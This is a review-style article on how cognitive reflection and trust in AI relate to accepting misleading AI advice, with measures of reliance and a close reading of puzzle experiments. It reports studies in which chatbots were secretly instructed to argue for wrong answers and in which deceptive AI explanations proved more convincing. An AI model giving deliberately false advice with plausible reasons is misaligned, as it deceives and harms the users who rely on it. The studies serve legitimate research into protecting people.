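# Cognitive reflection, trust in AI and susceptibility to misleading AI advice

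## Misleading AI advice and the traits expected to guard against it

Misleading AI advice is advice from an AI system that points to a false or worse answer, whether by error or by design. Psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction study who follows such advice. Much of their work concerns how people differ in cognitive reflection, the tendency to check and override a wrong first intuition, and in trust in AI, the expectation that an AI system will give good advice. A natural guess is that people are more likely to accept misleading advice if they are less reflective or more trusting of AI.

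Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied people working with ChatGPT. One question in the study was whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo. A person might correctly answer yes, then ask an AI system, which replies that the two cities are tied because Paris hosted in 1900 and 1924 and Tokyo in 1964 and 2021. Those dates are all correct, but the reply leaves out Paris 2024, so its conclusion is wrong. The person can then keep the first answer or revise it.

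The reply could be an honest error, which a language model whose training data ended before the summer of 2024 might well make. It could also be deception, meaning that whoever set up the system instructed it to argue for the wrong answer. Experimenters do this routinely. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave a chatbot hidden instructions to return a tempting wrong answer with a short rationale on some puzzles. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, had GPT-3 complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because..." for false headlines.

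Readers have little to help them tell an AI's error from deception. Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean the reasons a language model gives for why its answer is correct, which need not describe how the model arrived at it. These reasons therefore reveal nothing about why a wrong answer is wrong. The style of an explanation probably does not help much either. Danry and colleagues found no statistical difference between their honest and deceptive explanations in word count, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity. However, they compared a small set (28 headlines and 28 trivia statements, each with one explanation of each kind) after filtering the explanations for quality, so subtler cues may exist.

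With experience, users can learn to expect unintended errors on topics where a system is weak, such as recent events, because these errors tend to cluster there. Experience is less help against deliberate falsehoods, which can appear on any topic, including those where the system has always been right.

### Cognitive reflection and related traits

The standard illustration of cognitive reflection is a puzzle about a bat and a ball. Together they cost $1.10, and the price of the bat is $1.00 higher than that of the ball. What is the price of the ball? Most people think of 10 cents at once. If the ball costs *b* dollars, however, the bat costs *b* + 1.00, and the two prices must add up to 1.10:

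*b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2*b* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.05.

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Checking this takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge beyond the puzzle.

The psychologist Shane Frederick combined this puzzle with two others like it to make the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which he presented in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005). In one of the added puzzles, 5 machines need 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and the solver must work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 (the tempting answer is 100 minutes, the correct one 5 minutes). In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the solver must work out how many days it took to cover half the lake (the tempting answer is 24 days, the correct one 47 days).

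The test draws on the dual-process account of thinking, which distinguishes fast, effortless processes from slow, effortful ones. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West labelled these System 1 and System 2. Recognising one's mathematics teacher uses System 1, while finding the square root of 19,163 requires System 2 because no number springs to mind. The bat-and-ball puzzle can engage both. System 1 supplies the answer "10 cents". If System 2 checks this answer, the person notices the conflict, drops the answer and works out another. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that this division is simplistic and has its critics, but most research on reflection and misinformation uses it.

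Frederick offered several pieces of evidence that the wrong answer comes to mind first. The predicted wrong answers were by far the most common errors. People who solved the puzzle had often crossed out 10 cents beside their answer of 5 cents, but nobody had crossed out 5 cents in favour of 10. Those who answered 10 cents estimated that 92 per cent of others would solve the puzzle, while those who answered 5 cents estimated 62 per cent. The people who were wrong had noticed no difficulty, and someone who sees no difficulty has no reason to question an AI adviser that agrees.

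Even able people often fail the test. Across 35 studies with a total of 3,428 respondents, mostly American undergraduates, 33 per cent solved none of the three items and 17 per cent solved all of them. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the highest-scoring location, just under half solved all three.

Three other traits overlap with cognitive reflection, and studies of AI advice sometimes treat them as interchangeable with it.

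*Need for cognition* is how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking. Researchers measure it by questionnaire, with statements such as "the notion of thinking abstractly is appealing to me". In Frederick's data it correlated only .22 with CRT scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so people who say they like thinking often still give intuitive wrong answers such as 10 cents.

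*Actively open-minded thinking* is the tendency to look for evidence against one's own view and weigh it fairly. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* describes it as a combination of reflectiveness, tolerance for ambiguity and willingness to accept new information that contradicts a favoured belief. Its effect on how people respond to AI advice is hard to predict. In the Olympics case, the person starts out right and the AI supplies the contrary evidence, so openness without a further check could lead them to the wrong answer.

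*Fluid intelligence* is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which researchers measure with timed tests. Stanovich later divided System 2 into an "algorithmic mind", which sets a person's processing capacity, and a "reflective mind", which holds thinking dispositions and determines when to use that capacity. On this view, a clever person can fail the bat-and-ball puzzle because they never check their answer. *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* argues that the CRT captures "miserly processing", the habit of using as little mental effort as possible, in a way that intelligence tests do not.

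The CRT does not cleanly separate reflection from cognitive ability. CRT scores correlated .43 with the Wonderlic, a 12-minute test of general cognitive ability, and .46 with scores on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance examination. Some critics hold that the CRT is mainly a test of numeracy. Frederick defined cognitive reflection as an "ability or disposition", which leaves open whether low scorers cannot find the right answer or do not bother to. If the CRT measures a habit of checking, an interface that prompts people to check might protect low scorers as well as high scorers, but a lack of ability would be much harder to make up for.

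### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust in AI is an attitude, whereas reliance is the behaviour of following its advice. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of why people use automated systems too much or too little, draws this distinction. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual stands to lose something. In its model, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill can all affect whether trust leads to reliance. A person may distrust a chatbot and still copy its answer because checking would take an hour. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did with the advice.

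Lee and See use the term calibration for the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. In one of their examples of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another example, operators in some paper mills distrusted automated controllers and rejected them, even though the controllers could have helped. The corresponding behaviours with AI advice are overreliance, which is following the advice when it is wrong, and underreliance, which is rejecting it when it is right.

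A user's trust can match an AI's average accuracy without helping the user tell right answers from wrong ones. If an AI answers eight out of ten questions correctly, a user who expects that accuracy and follows every answer will accept two wrong ones. A warier user who rejects five answers at random will, on average, avoid one wrong answer and lose four correct ones. Neither user shows discrimination, which means following right advice more often than wrong advice. Lee and See's related concept of resolution describes how finely a person's trust tracks differences in what a system can do. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, go further and argue that people have to adjust their trust case by case when every decision carries high stakes.

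Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The usual definition comes from aviation research by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, and *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) applies it to hiring software. The definition covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a lawyer overlooks a clause that a contract-checking tool missed. In a commission error, a person follows an incorrect directive or recommendation from the system, as someone would by accepting the AI's answer about the Olympics.

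Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach also found a mismatch between people's awareness of bias and their reliance on an algorithm. Their participants reviewed job applicants whom an algorithm had apparently scored, and some participants saw biased scores. About 60 per cent of those participants did not notice the bias, even when asked. Yet as a group, the participants who saw biased scores changed more of them than those who saw unbiased scores.

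### Why researchers expected reflection to protect

Before AI advisers became common, research had linked cognitive reflection to better judgement of another kind of misleading material, false news. In *Lazy, not biased*, Pennycook and Rand (2018) asked American participants to rate the accuracy of true and false headlines presented as Facebook posts, and then to take a seven-item version of the CRT. The main outcome was discernment, the difference between a person's ratings of true and false headlines. CRT scores correlated with discernment at .27 in the first study (802 people, 30 headlines) and .22 in the second (2,644 people, 24 headlines). Adjusting for age, gender, education and political conservatism reduced these correlations only slightly.

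Pennycook and Rand found no sign that better reasoners were more willing to accept false news that favoured their own political side. Their studies were designed to test this prediction, which comes from a competing theory by the legal scholar Dan Kahan that people use reasoning to defend the beliefs of their political group. Among Hillary Clinton's supporters in the first study, higher CRT scores went with less belief in false headlines that favoured Democrats (a correlation of −.25). Among Donald Trump's supporters, the correlation between CRT scores and belief in false headlines that favoured Republicans was close to zero in the first study (−.08) and clearly negative in the second (−.14).

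These results are correlations from samples recruited on an online work platform, and their size is typical of research on individual differences. A correlation of .27 means that CRT scores account for about 7 per cent of the variation in discernment. This association came mostly from disbelief in false headlines, since the link between CRT scores and belief in true ones was weak and sometimes absent. The results for sharing were less encouraging than those for belief. When Pennycook and Rand asked people which headlines they would share, high scorers were more reluctant to share any headline, true or false. Among Clinton supporters in the first study, CRT scores correlated at −.26 with willingness to share both false and true Republican-leaning headlines, which reflects general caution rather than an ability to tell them apart.

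In a later meta-analysis, *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) analysed a much larger body of data, pooling 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people in 31 American experiments. They separated caution from discrimination using signal detection theory, a statistical method that estimates how well a person tells true items from false ones and, separately, how far the person leans towards answering "true" or "false" regardless of the item.

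| Factor | Effect on telling true from false | Effect on leaning towards "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Higher CRT score | 0.66 | −0.19 |
| Older age | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| More education | 0.07 (not credibly different from zero) | 0.10 |
| Headline fits the person's politics | 0.10 (not credibly different from zero) | 0.29 |

The figure for CRT scores is substantial, given that the average person's ability to tell true headlines from false ones was 1.19 on the same scale. High scorers were also somewhat more inclined to call any headline false. Education had no credible effect on the ability to tell true from false, which suggests that it cannot explain the CRT result.

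Sultan and colleagues found a small effect of the kind Kahan predicted: political fit swayed the judgements of reflective people slightly more than those of others (0.16). They advise caution because several large studies had looked for the effect and not found it. They also point out that nobody quite knows what high scorers do differently. High scorers may put in more effort, suppress a first impulse, or draw on better cues.

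There is some causal evidence that deliberation helps people recognise misinformation. In the experiment reported in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, people given less time to judge headlines were worse at telling true from false, but did not lean more towards either answer. The evidence that need for cognition protects against misinformation is weaker. According to *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents*, some studies find little or no consistent link between that trait and susceptibility to misinformation once they account for general cognitive ability.

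The same reasoning seems to apply to AI advice. A person can accept a false headline or a chatbot's wrong answer at once, or stop to check it. If reflective people check more, they should catch more of the errors.

### Why an AI's reasons might defeat reflection

Unlike a headline, a chatbot usually gives reasons for its claims. This difference could weaken the protection or even reverse it, and some of the grounds for thinking so come from the headline research.

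To find out how reflective people recognised false headlines, Pennycook and Rand calculated the correlation between CRT scores and belief for each political headline, then compared it with how plausible a separate group had judged the headline to be. The two were strongly correlated (.80 among Clinton supporters and .82 among Trump supporters). Reflective people were less likely to believe implausible headlines and, if anything, more likely to believe plausible ones. The false stories in these studies were mostly far-fetched, so plausibility was a good guide to truth. An AI that supplies a sensible reason for a false claim makes the claim more plausible, and so may remove the cue that reflective readers were using. This is an extrapolation, because most of the plausible headlines in the set were true and the data therefore show little about how reflective people treat a well-supported falsehood.

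An AI's explanations may also persuade the people who read them most carefully. Frederick, summarising earlier research, notes that people high in need for cognition are more influenced by the quality of an argument. This helps them when good arguments lead to true conclusions. But if an AI system can write a good argument for either side, the quality of its argument is no longer evidence that the conclusion is true, and a reader who skips the explanation may be safer than one who studies it.

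Shaw and Nave describe a different way people can be misled, in which they never start checking the answer. In the dual-process account, people engage System 2 when they sense conflict or uncertainty. A fluent and confident answer can make further thought seem unnecessary, and an AI that repeats the intuitive answer of 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem gives people another reason to accept it. Shaw and Nave also allow that an answer that violates a person's expectations may prompt more deliberation than there would have been without the AI.

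People also need relevant knowledge for reflection to help. Pennycook and Rand suggest that analytic thinking fails to bring people together on climate change because even the most reflective members of the public lack the training to judge the evidence. Similarly, in the Olympics case, a person who does not remember the 2024 Games can examine the AI's reply at length and find nothing wrong with the dates.

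However, reflective people can set aside how plausible something sounds. Pennycook and Rand cite work on deductive puzzles in which a valid conclusion is hard to believe. High CRT scorers were less likely to be misled by these puzzles because they could check the logic on the page.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a person can detect the falsehood using the information they have. If an AI gives 10 cents as the price of the ball in the bat-and-ball problem, a reflective person can add up the prices and reject the answer, however convincing the explanation sounds. The case that reflection protects people is strong for errors like this, but much weaker when an AI gives a coherent but incomplete account of a news event, because careful reading may only confirm that the account is coherent.

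## How researchers test whether a trait protects

Researchers usually test who resists misleading advice by asking participants a question, showing them an AI's advice and then letting them revise their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found this design in 20.

The first answer shows what a person thought before the AI could influence them. This is especially important in research on traits, because reflective people may start with better answers. Suppose an AI gives wrong advice on 20 two-option questions and never changes anyone's mind. A participant who was right on 15 at first will still agree with the AI on 5, and a participant who was right on 10 will still agree with it on 10. Judging by final answers alone, a researcher would conclude that the first participant resisted the AI better, although it influenced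 neither of them.

The design differs from everyday use, in which people often consult a chatbot before they have a view of their own. Committing to an answer might also make people reluctant to give it up. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction first were about as accurate as those who saw the AI's prediction from the start, which suggests that the order makes little difference.

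The design also needs questions with a right answer. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) point out that most research on overreliance has used such questions. To study writing, they instead measured how closely participants' texts resembled the AI's suggestions.

### Measures of reliance

The simplest measures are two follow rates, *H*, the share of right advice that a person follows, and *F*, the share of wrong advice that they follow. *F* measures overreliance, and 1 − *H* measures underreliance. Some researchers count every final answer that matches the AI's as following, while others count only cases in which the person first disagreed and then switched. The first method gives higher rates, so figures from different experiments are not always comparable.

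When answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's answer:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If someone estimates a town's population at 40,000, the AI suggests 60,000 and the person settles on 45,000, the weight given to the advice is 5,000 ÷ 20,000, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first answer. It also doesn't reflect whether the advice was right, so someone with a low average weight could be a good judge of advice or could be ignoring all of it.

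Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that do take this into account:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the AI agrees with the person's first answer, because nobody can tell whether a person who then keeps that answer is relying on the AI or on themselves.

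The two measures are informative only together. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice that was wrong half the time. Those who saw no explanations had a relative AI reliance of 30 per cent and a relative self-reliance of 72 per cent, so they switched to wrong advice in 28 per cent of cases, almost as often as they switched to right advice. They barely distinguished right advice from wrong and seem to have been reluctant to change their minds at all, although Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

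People were somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong in a larger body of data. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to right advice in 34 per cent of cases and to wrong advice in 20 per cent. Changing how advice is explained can also move Schemmer and colleagues' two measures in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples increased relative AI reliance and reduced relative self-reliance, as one would expect if people simply followed the AI more.

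### Being misled less without judging better

Three hypothetical users illustrate the difference between general distrust and discrimination between right and wrong advice. They all use an AI that is right on 80 of 100 two-option questions. User A follows half of the right advice and half of the wrong advice. User B follows 90 per cent of each. User C follows 90 per cent of the right advice but only 40 per cent of the wrong advice.

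With two options, a person who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer. If *p* is the share of questions on which the AI is right, then:

accuracy = *pH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*)

User A, for example, gets 40 questions right by following the AI and 10 by rejecting it.

| User | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Right final answers (of 100) | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Bias (*c*) |
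|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 72 | 18 | 74 | 0 | −1.28 |
| C | 72 | 8 | 84 | 1.53 | −0.51 |

The AI misleads A on 10 questions and B on 18, yet B ends up far more accurate. A study that counted only how often people followed wrong advice would suggest that A is better protected than B, although A is just more distrustful. Of the three, only C can tell right advice from wrong.

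The last two columns come from signal detection theory, the method that Sultan and colleagues used for headlines. Here it treats following right advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. The calculation converts each follow rate into a *z* value, its position on a normal curve in standard deviations, so that *z*(0.5) = 0, *z*(0.9) = 1.28 and *z*(0.4) = −0.25. Sensitivity and bias are then:

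*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

For C, *d′* is 1.28 + 0.25, or about 1.53. A *d′* of 0 means no discrimination, and a negative *c* means a tendency to follow the AI. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to tests of how well people check an AI's work, where both excessive acceptance and reflexive suspicion count as faults.

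The calculation fails for a person who follows all or none of the advice of one kind, because *z*(0) and *z*(1) are infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of times the person followed the advice and 1 to the number of items. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used this correction to measure how well people told AI teammates from human ones, then correlated participants' *d′* with their personality scores. The same approach would work for testing whether CRT scores predict how well people tell right advice from wrong.

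Even someone who judges advice well can be too wary of it. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, C could raise their accuracy slightly, from 84 to about 85, by following the AI more readily, accepting 95 per cent of its right advice and 55 per cent of its wrong advice. C would then be misled on 11 questions instead of 8, but their accuracy would still rise because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice.

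How much distrust lowers a person's score therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right on only 50 of the 100 questions, A and B would both score 50. About half the advice was wrong in the experiments by Schemmer and colleagues and by Danry and colleagues, so habitually rejecting advice would lower participants' scores much less than it would with an AI that is usually right.

Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of overreliance can mislead researchers about what is going wrong. For example, user B cannot tell right advice from wrong and would score 80 by following all of it, so B relies on the AI too little. Yet B appears to rely on it too much, because 18 of B's 26 errors come from following wrong advice.

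To separate the two problems, Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Suppose two people each disagree with an AI 40 times, and the AI is right 30 of those times. Always following the AI would give a baseline of 30 right answers. If the available information settles every case, the ideal decision-maker gets all 40 right.

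The first person follows the AI 20 times, always when it is right, and scores 30. The second follows it 30 times, the ideal number, but the AI is wrong in 5 of those cases, so this person also scores 30. Guo and colleagues would attribute the first person's shortfall of 10 entirely to *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too rarely or too often, and the second person's to *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. They divide each loss by the gap between the baseline and ideal scores, which is also 10 here, so the first person's reliance loss and the second person's discrimination loss both equal 1.

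In a reanalysis of an experiment with questions from a law school admission test, participants had relied on the AI somewhat too much, but nearly all of the loss came from poor discrimination. The main method assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows the answer to every question, so it probably overstates how much discrimination a real person could achieve. A more conservative method reportedly supported the same conclusions.

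### Testing for moderation

If a trait protects people through better discrimination, the gap between their follow rates for right and wrong advice should grow as the trait increases. Researchers can test this with a regression that includes every piece of advice a participant received:

*z*(probability of following) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × Wrong + *b*₂ × Trait + *b*₃ × Wrong × Trait

"Wrong" is 1 for wrong advice and 0 for right advice. "Trait" is a measure such as a CRT score, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The coefficient *b*₂ is the trait's effect on following right advice, and *b*₂ + *b*₃ is its effect on following wrong advice. The interaction coefficient *b*₃ is the second effect minus the first, and a negative value would show protection through discrimination. In this version of the model, each additional standard deviation of the trait changes *d′* by −*b*₃.

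Suppose people with average CRT scores behave like User B. If people who score one standard deviation higher behave like User C, *b*₂ is 0 and *b*₃ is −1.53, so the trait makes them reject more wrong advice but not more correct advice. If they behave like User A instead, *b*₂ is −1.28 and *b*₃ is 0, so the trait makes them reject more of both. An experiment in which all the advice is wrong cannot distinguish these cases, because it can estimate only the sum *b*₂ + *b*₃, which is negative in both.

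Danry and colleagues used a more elaborate version, in which participants rated how true a headline was on a scale from 1 to 5, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their rating. The regression included the trait and all its interactions with three factors: whether the headline was true, whether the AI was deceptive and whether it gave an explanation. If a trait protects, deception would raise belief in false headlines less among people who score higher on it, so the interaction between the trait and deception would be negative. For true headlines the interaction would be positive, because deception would lower these people's belief less. A further interaction with explanations tests whether the protection weakens when the AI gives reasons.

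Interactions like these are hard to detect. If half of the participants see explanations and half do not, researchers estimate the trait's effect separately in each half. The standard error of the difference between these estimates is twice that of a single estimate from the whole sample, so equal precision requires four times as many people. Danry and colleagues had 23,840 ratings, but each person had the same CRT score for all 20 of their ratings. For the headlines, the comparison is between 289 people who saw no explanations and 300 who did.

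A non-significant interaction therefore does not show that a trait has no effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the same kind of test with explanations in place of a trait. The interaction was 0.143 (standard error 0.165, *p* = .387), giving a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.18 to 0.47. That interval includes zero, but its upper end corresponds to a 60 per cent difference in odds. To argue that an effect is negligible, researchers need to decide in advance what range of effects counts as negligible and show that the plausible values lie within it. Berger and colleagues did so when they compared ways of combining human and AI judgements, treating differences of up to one percentage point as negligible.

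Researchers also cannot infer a change from a significant result in one study and a non-significant result in another. For example, CRT scores predict how well people judge headlines on their own. If they did not significantly predict resistance to an AI's advice, this alone would not show that the AI had removed the protection.

### Measuring reflection and trust

Imprecise measures make real relationships look weaker. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people, as opposed to chance. The correlation that researchers can expect to observe is:

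observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If cognitive reflection and resistance to wrong advice have a true correlation of 0.30, and their measures have reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.70, the observed correlation will be about 0.19. A study needs about 85 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, but about 206 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.19.

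A longer test helps. Peh and colleagues give the standard Spearman–Brown formula for a test made *k* times as long with equivalent items, where *ρ* is the original reliability:

new reliability = *kρ* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

If a three-item CRT has a reliability of 0.60, a seven-item version should reach about 0.78. The observed correlation in the example would rise to 0.22, and the required sample would fall to about 158. Danry and colleagues gave each participant three items drawn at random from a longer version of the CRT, so some participants may have taken harder tests than others, which would add further noise.

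Measures of resistance can be just as imprecise. Each participant in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment judged 16 reviews and received wrong advice on 8. Since first answers were right only slightly more than half the time, each person's relative self-reliance was based on four or five reviews. That is enough to compare the averages of two large groups, but too few to show reliably which individuals are most easily misled.

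Many participants also already know some of the CRT items, often 40 to 50 per cent or more of online and student samples, according to research summarised in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026). A person who remembers that the ball costs 5 cents has no wrong intuition to override. Newer items can be too easy. In Lau and colleagues' study, 84 per cent of participants correctly answered that a farmer with 15 sheep has 8 left after "all but 8 died". Online participants may also get help from a chatbot. Welzel and Vincent excluded 7 of 54 participants for using outside tools against instructions, although theirs was a writing task.

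CRT scores also overlap with numeracy, a problem that a larger sample cannot solve. If high scorers reject an AI's wrong answers to arithmetic puzzles, they may simply be better at arithmetic. To attribute the result to reflection, a researcher needs to measure numeracy and general cognitive ability as well, and to include the interaction of each with wrong advice in the regression. The case for reflection is also stronger if the result holds for errors that people can detect without calculation.

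The questionnaires researchers use to assess trust do not all measure the same thing. A widely used scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000 has 12 statements about an automated system. Some express trust, and others express suspicion, such as that the system is deceptive. Danry and colleagues instead asked six questions based on a theory that divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. A user may think a chatbot is very capable but still doubt the motives of whoever set it up. Someone who expects errors and someone who expects deception could get the same total score, although they might respond to advice differently.

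Questionnaire scores predict behaviour only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers to a questionnaire about trusting and relying on the AI correlated .425 with how often they followed its recommendations, accounting for 18 per cent of the variation. This correlation does not show whether the more trusting participants were worse at rejecting wrong advice.

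Both Danry and colleagues and Schemmer and colleagues gave their trust questionnaires after the task, when the advice might have changed participants' trust. A participant who notices several false explanations is likely to report low trust at the end. Low trust will then be associated with resistance to the AI, even if this person began with high trust and resisted because they knew the facts. People who followed the AI may also report more trust to justify their choices. To test whether trust makes people easier to mislead, researchers need to measure it before the advice, and preferably again afterwards to see how it changed. This problem is less serious for the CRT, since a few pieces of advice are unlikely to change a person's ability to solve puzzles, though a long task may tire them.

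### The Critical Thinking in AI Use scale

Lau and colleagues instead asked people directly how they deal with AI output. Their Critical Thinking in AI Use scale has 13 statements in three groups, which cover checking AI content and its sources, wanting to understand how AI produces its answers, and reflecting on AI's wider consequences. One statement is "I try to check whether AI content is reliable". They developed and tested the scale in six studies with 1,341 people. Scores were fairly stable, correlating .70 after one week and .65 after two.

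In a sample of 376 people, scores on the scale correlated .36 with need for cognition and .20 with actively open-minded thinking, but they did not reliably predict scores on a four-item version of the CRT. The estimated relationship was slightly negative (*p* = .08) and accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation. Lau and colleagues attribute this to the CRT's familiar items and its overlap with numeracy and intelligence. These faults could hide a positive relationship, or people who say they check AI output may not be especially good at catching their own wrong intuitions. Peh and colleagues, discussing questionnaires on AI skills, similarly distinguish people's beliefs about their skill from the skill itself.

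The scale did predict performance in a task closer to everyday use. Lau and colleagues had 191 people judge 12 statements, half of them false, in a chatbot window with source links that were relevant, irrelevant, broken or missing. Each additional point on the five-point scale was associated with accuracy about 7 percentage points higher, and the scale accounted for 6 per cent of the variation in accuracy. The relationship was clearest when the chatbot supplied no useful source, which they interpret as a sign that high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere.

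However, participants gave only one answer to each statement, so high scorers may already have known more of the answers. The accuracy score also counted "unsure" as an error, and high scorers chose it less often when a useful source was missing. Part of their advantage could therefore come from being more willing to commit to an answer.

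## Consulting and following a wrong assistant: experiments with reasoning puzzles

An optional AI assistant can mislead people only if they consult it and then follow its answer. Shaw and Nave recorded both steps across three experiments, in which 1,372 participants made 9,593 attempts at puzzles. They preregistered the experiments by putting their predictions and planned analyses on record in advance.

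Participants worked through seven CRT items, reworded so that people who knew the famous versions would be less likely to recognise them. Those with access to AI had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each item. They could ask it anything or ignore it. If they asked about that item, hidden instructions made the assistant give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale.

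In Study 1, held in a university laboratory, the 121 people who worked without AI solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. The 238 people with the assistant solved 71.0 per cent of the puzzles on which it would give the right answer if asked, and 31.5 per cent of those on which it would give a wrong one. These figures include puzzles on which they never asked for help. They consulted the assistant on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time if it was wrong.

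The 79.8 per cent figure overstates how often the assistant changed participants' answers. Shaw and Nave did not collect a first answer before the advice, and the assistant's wrong answers were the ones that tempt people anyway. A participant who had already settled on the equivalent of "10 cents" therefore counts as having followed the assistant. The comparison with the group without AI gives a better estimate. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all the puzzles concerned, but participants asked for that advice on only 52.8 per cent of them. If the assistant had no effect when participants did not consult it, it caused about 27 extra errors for every 100 wrong answers it gave. Most of the other times participants followed wrong advice, they would probably have got the puzzle wrong without it.

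### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In Study 2, 485 people could consult the assistant on every puzzle but one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. People with the time limit consulted the assistant on 49.9 per cent of puzzles, about as often as the others (53.9 per cent), although Shaw and Nave had expected them to rely on it more.

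The time limit's effect on a person's score depended on how much they used the assistant. The 170 people who consulted it once or never solved 51.5 per cent of the puzzles without a time limit and 34.0 per cent with one. The 315 who consulted it more often solved 71.3 per cent even under time pressure when its advice was right, but only 12.1 per cent when its advice was wrong.

Study 3 tested whether payment and feedback would help people catch more of the assistant's errors. Of its 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong answers the assistant gave them, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had not just become more suspicious of everything the assistant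 said.

| Condition | Right advice followed once consulted | Wrong advice followed once consulted | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 |

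The *d′* values are calculated from the average rates in each row. They partly measure skill at puzzles, because someone who solves a puzzle alone will agree with right advice and disagree with wrong advice. Even so, the contrast is large. Participants with 30 seconds per puzzle did not discriminate between the two, while those with payment and feedback did so a good deal.

In Study 3, payment and feedback raised accuracy without AI from 42.4 to 64.2 per cent, and accuracy with wrong advice from 30.7 to 45.5 per cent. Shaw and Nave take this as evidence that people can start checking the assistant when they have a motive and some feedback. The larger gain without AI suggests a simpler explanation, that participants tried harder and so solved more puzzles of every kind. Even with payment and feedback, they did much worse with wrong advice than without AI. The experiment also cannot separate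 the effect of payment from that of feedback, and seven puzzles give people little chance to learn how reliable an adviser is. Experiments with whole conversations, such as those in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), are better suited to studying that learning.

### Which traits predicted consulting and which predicted following

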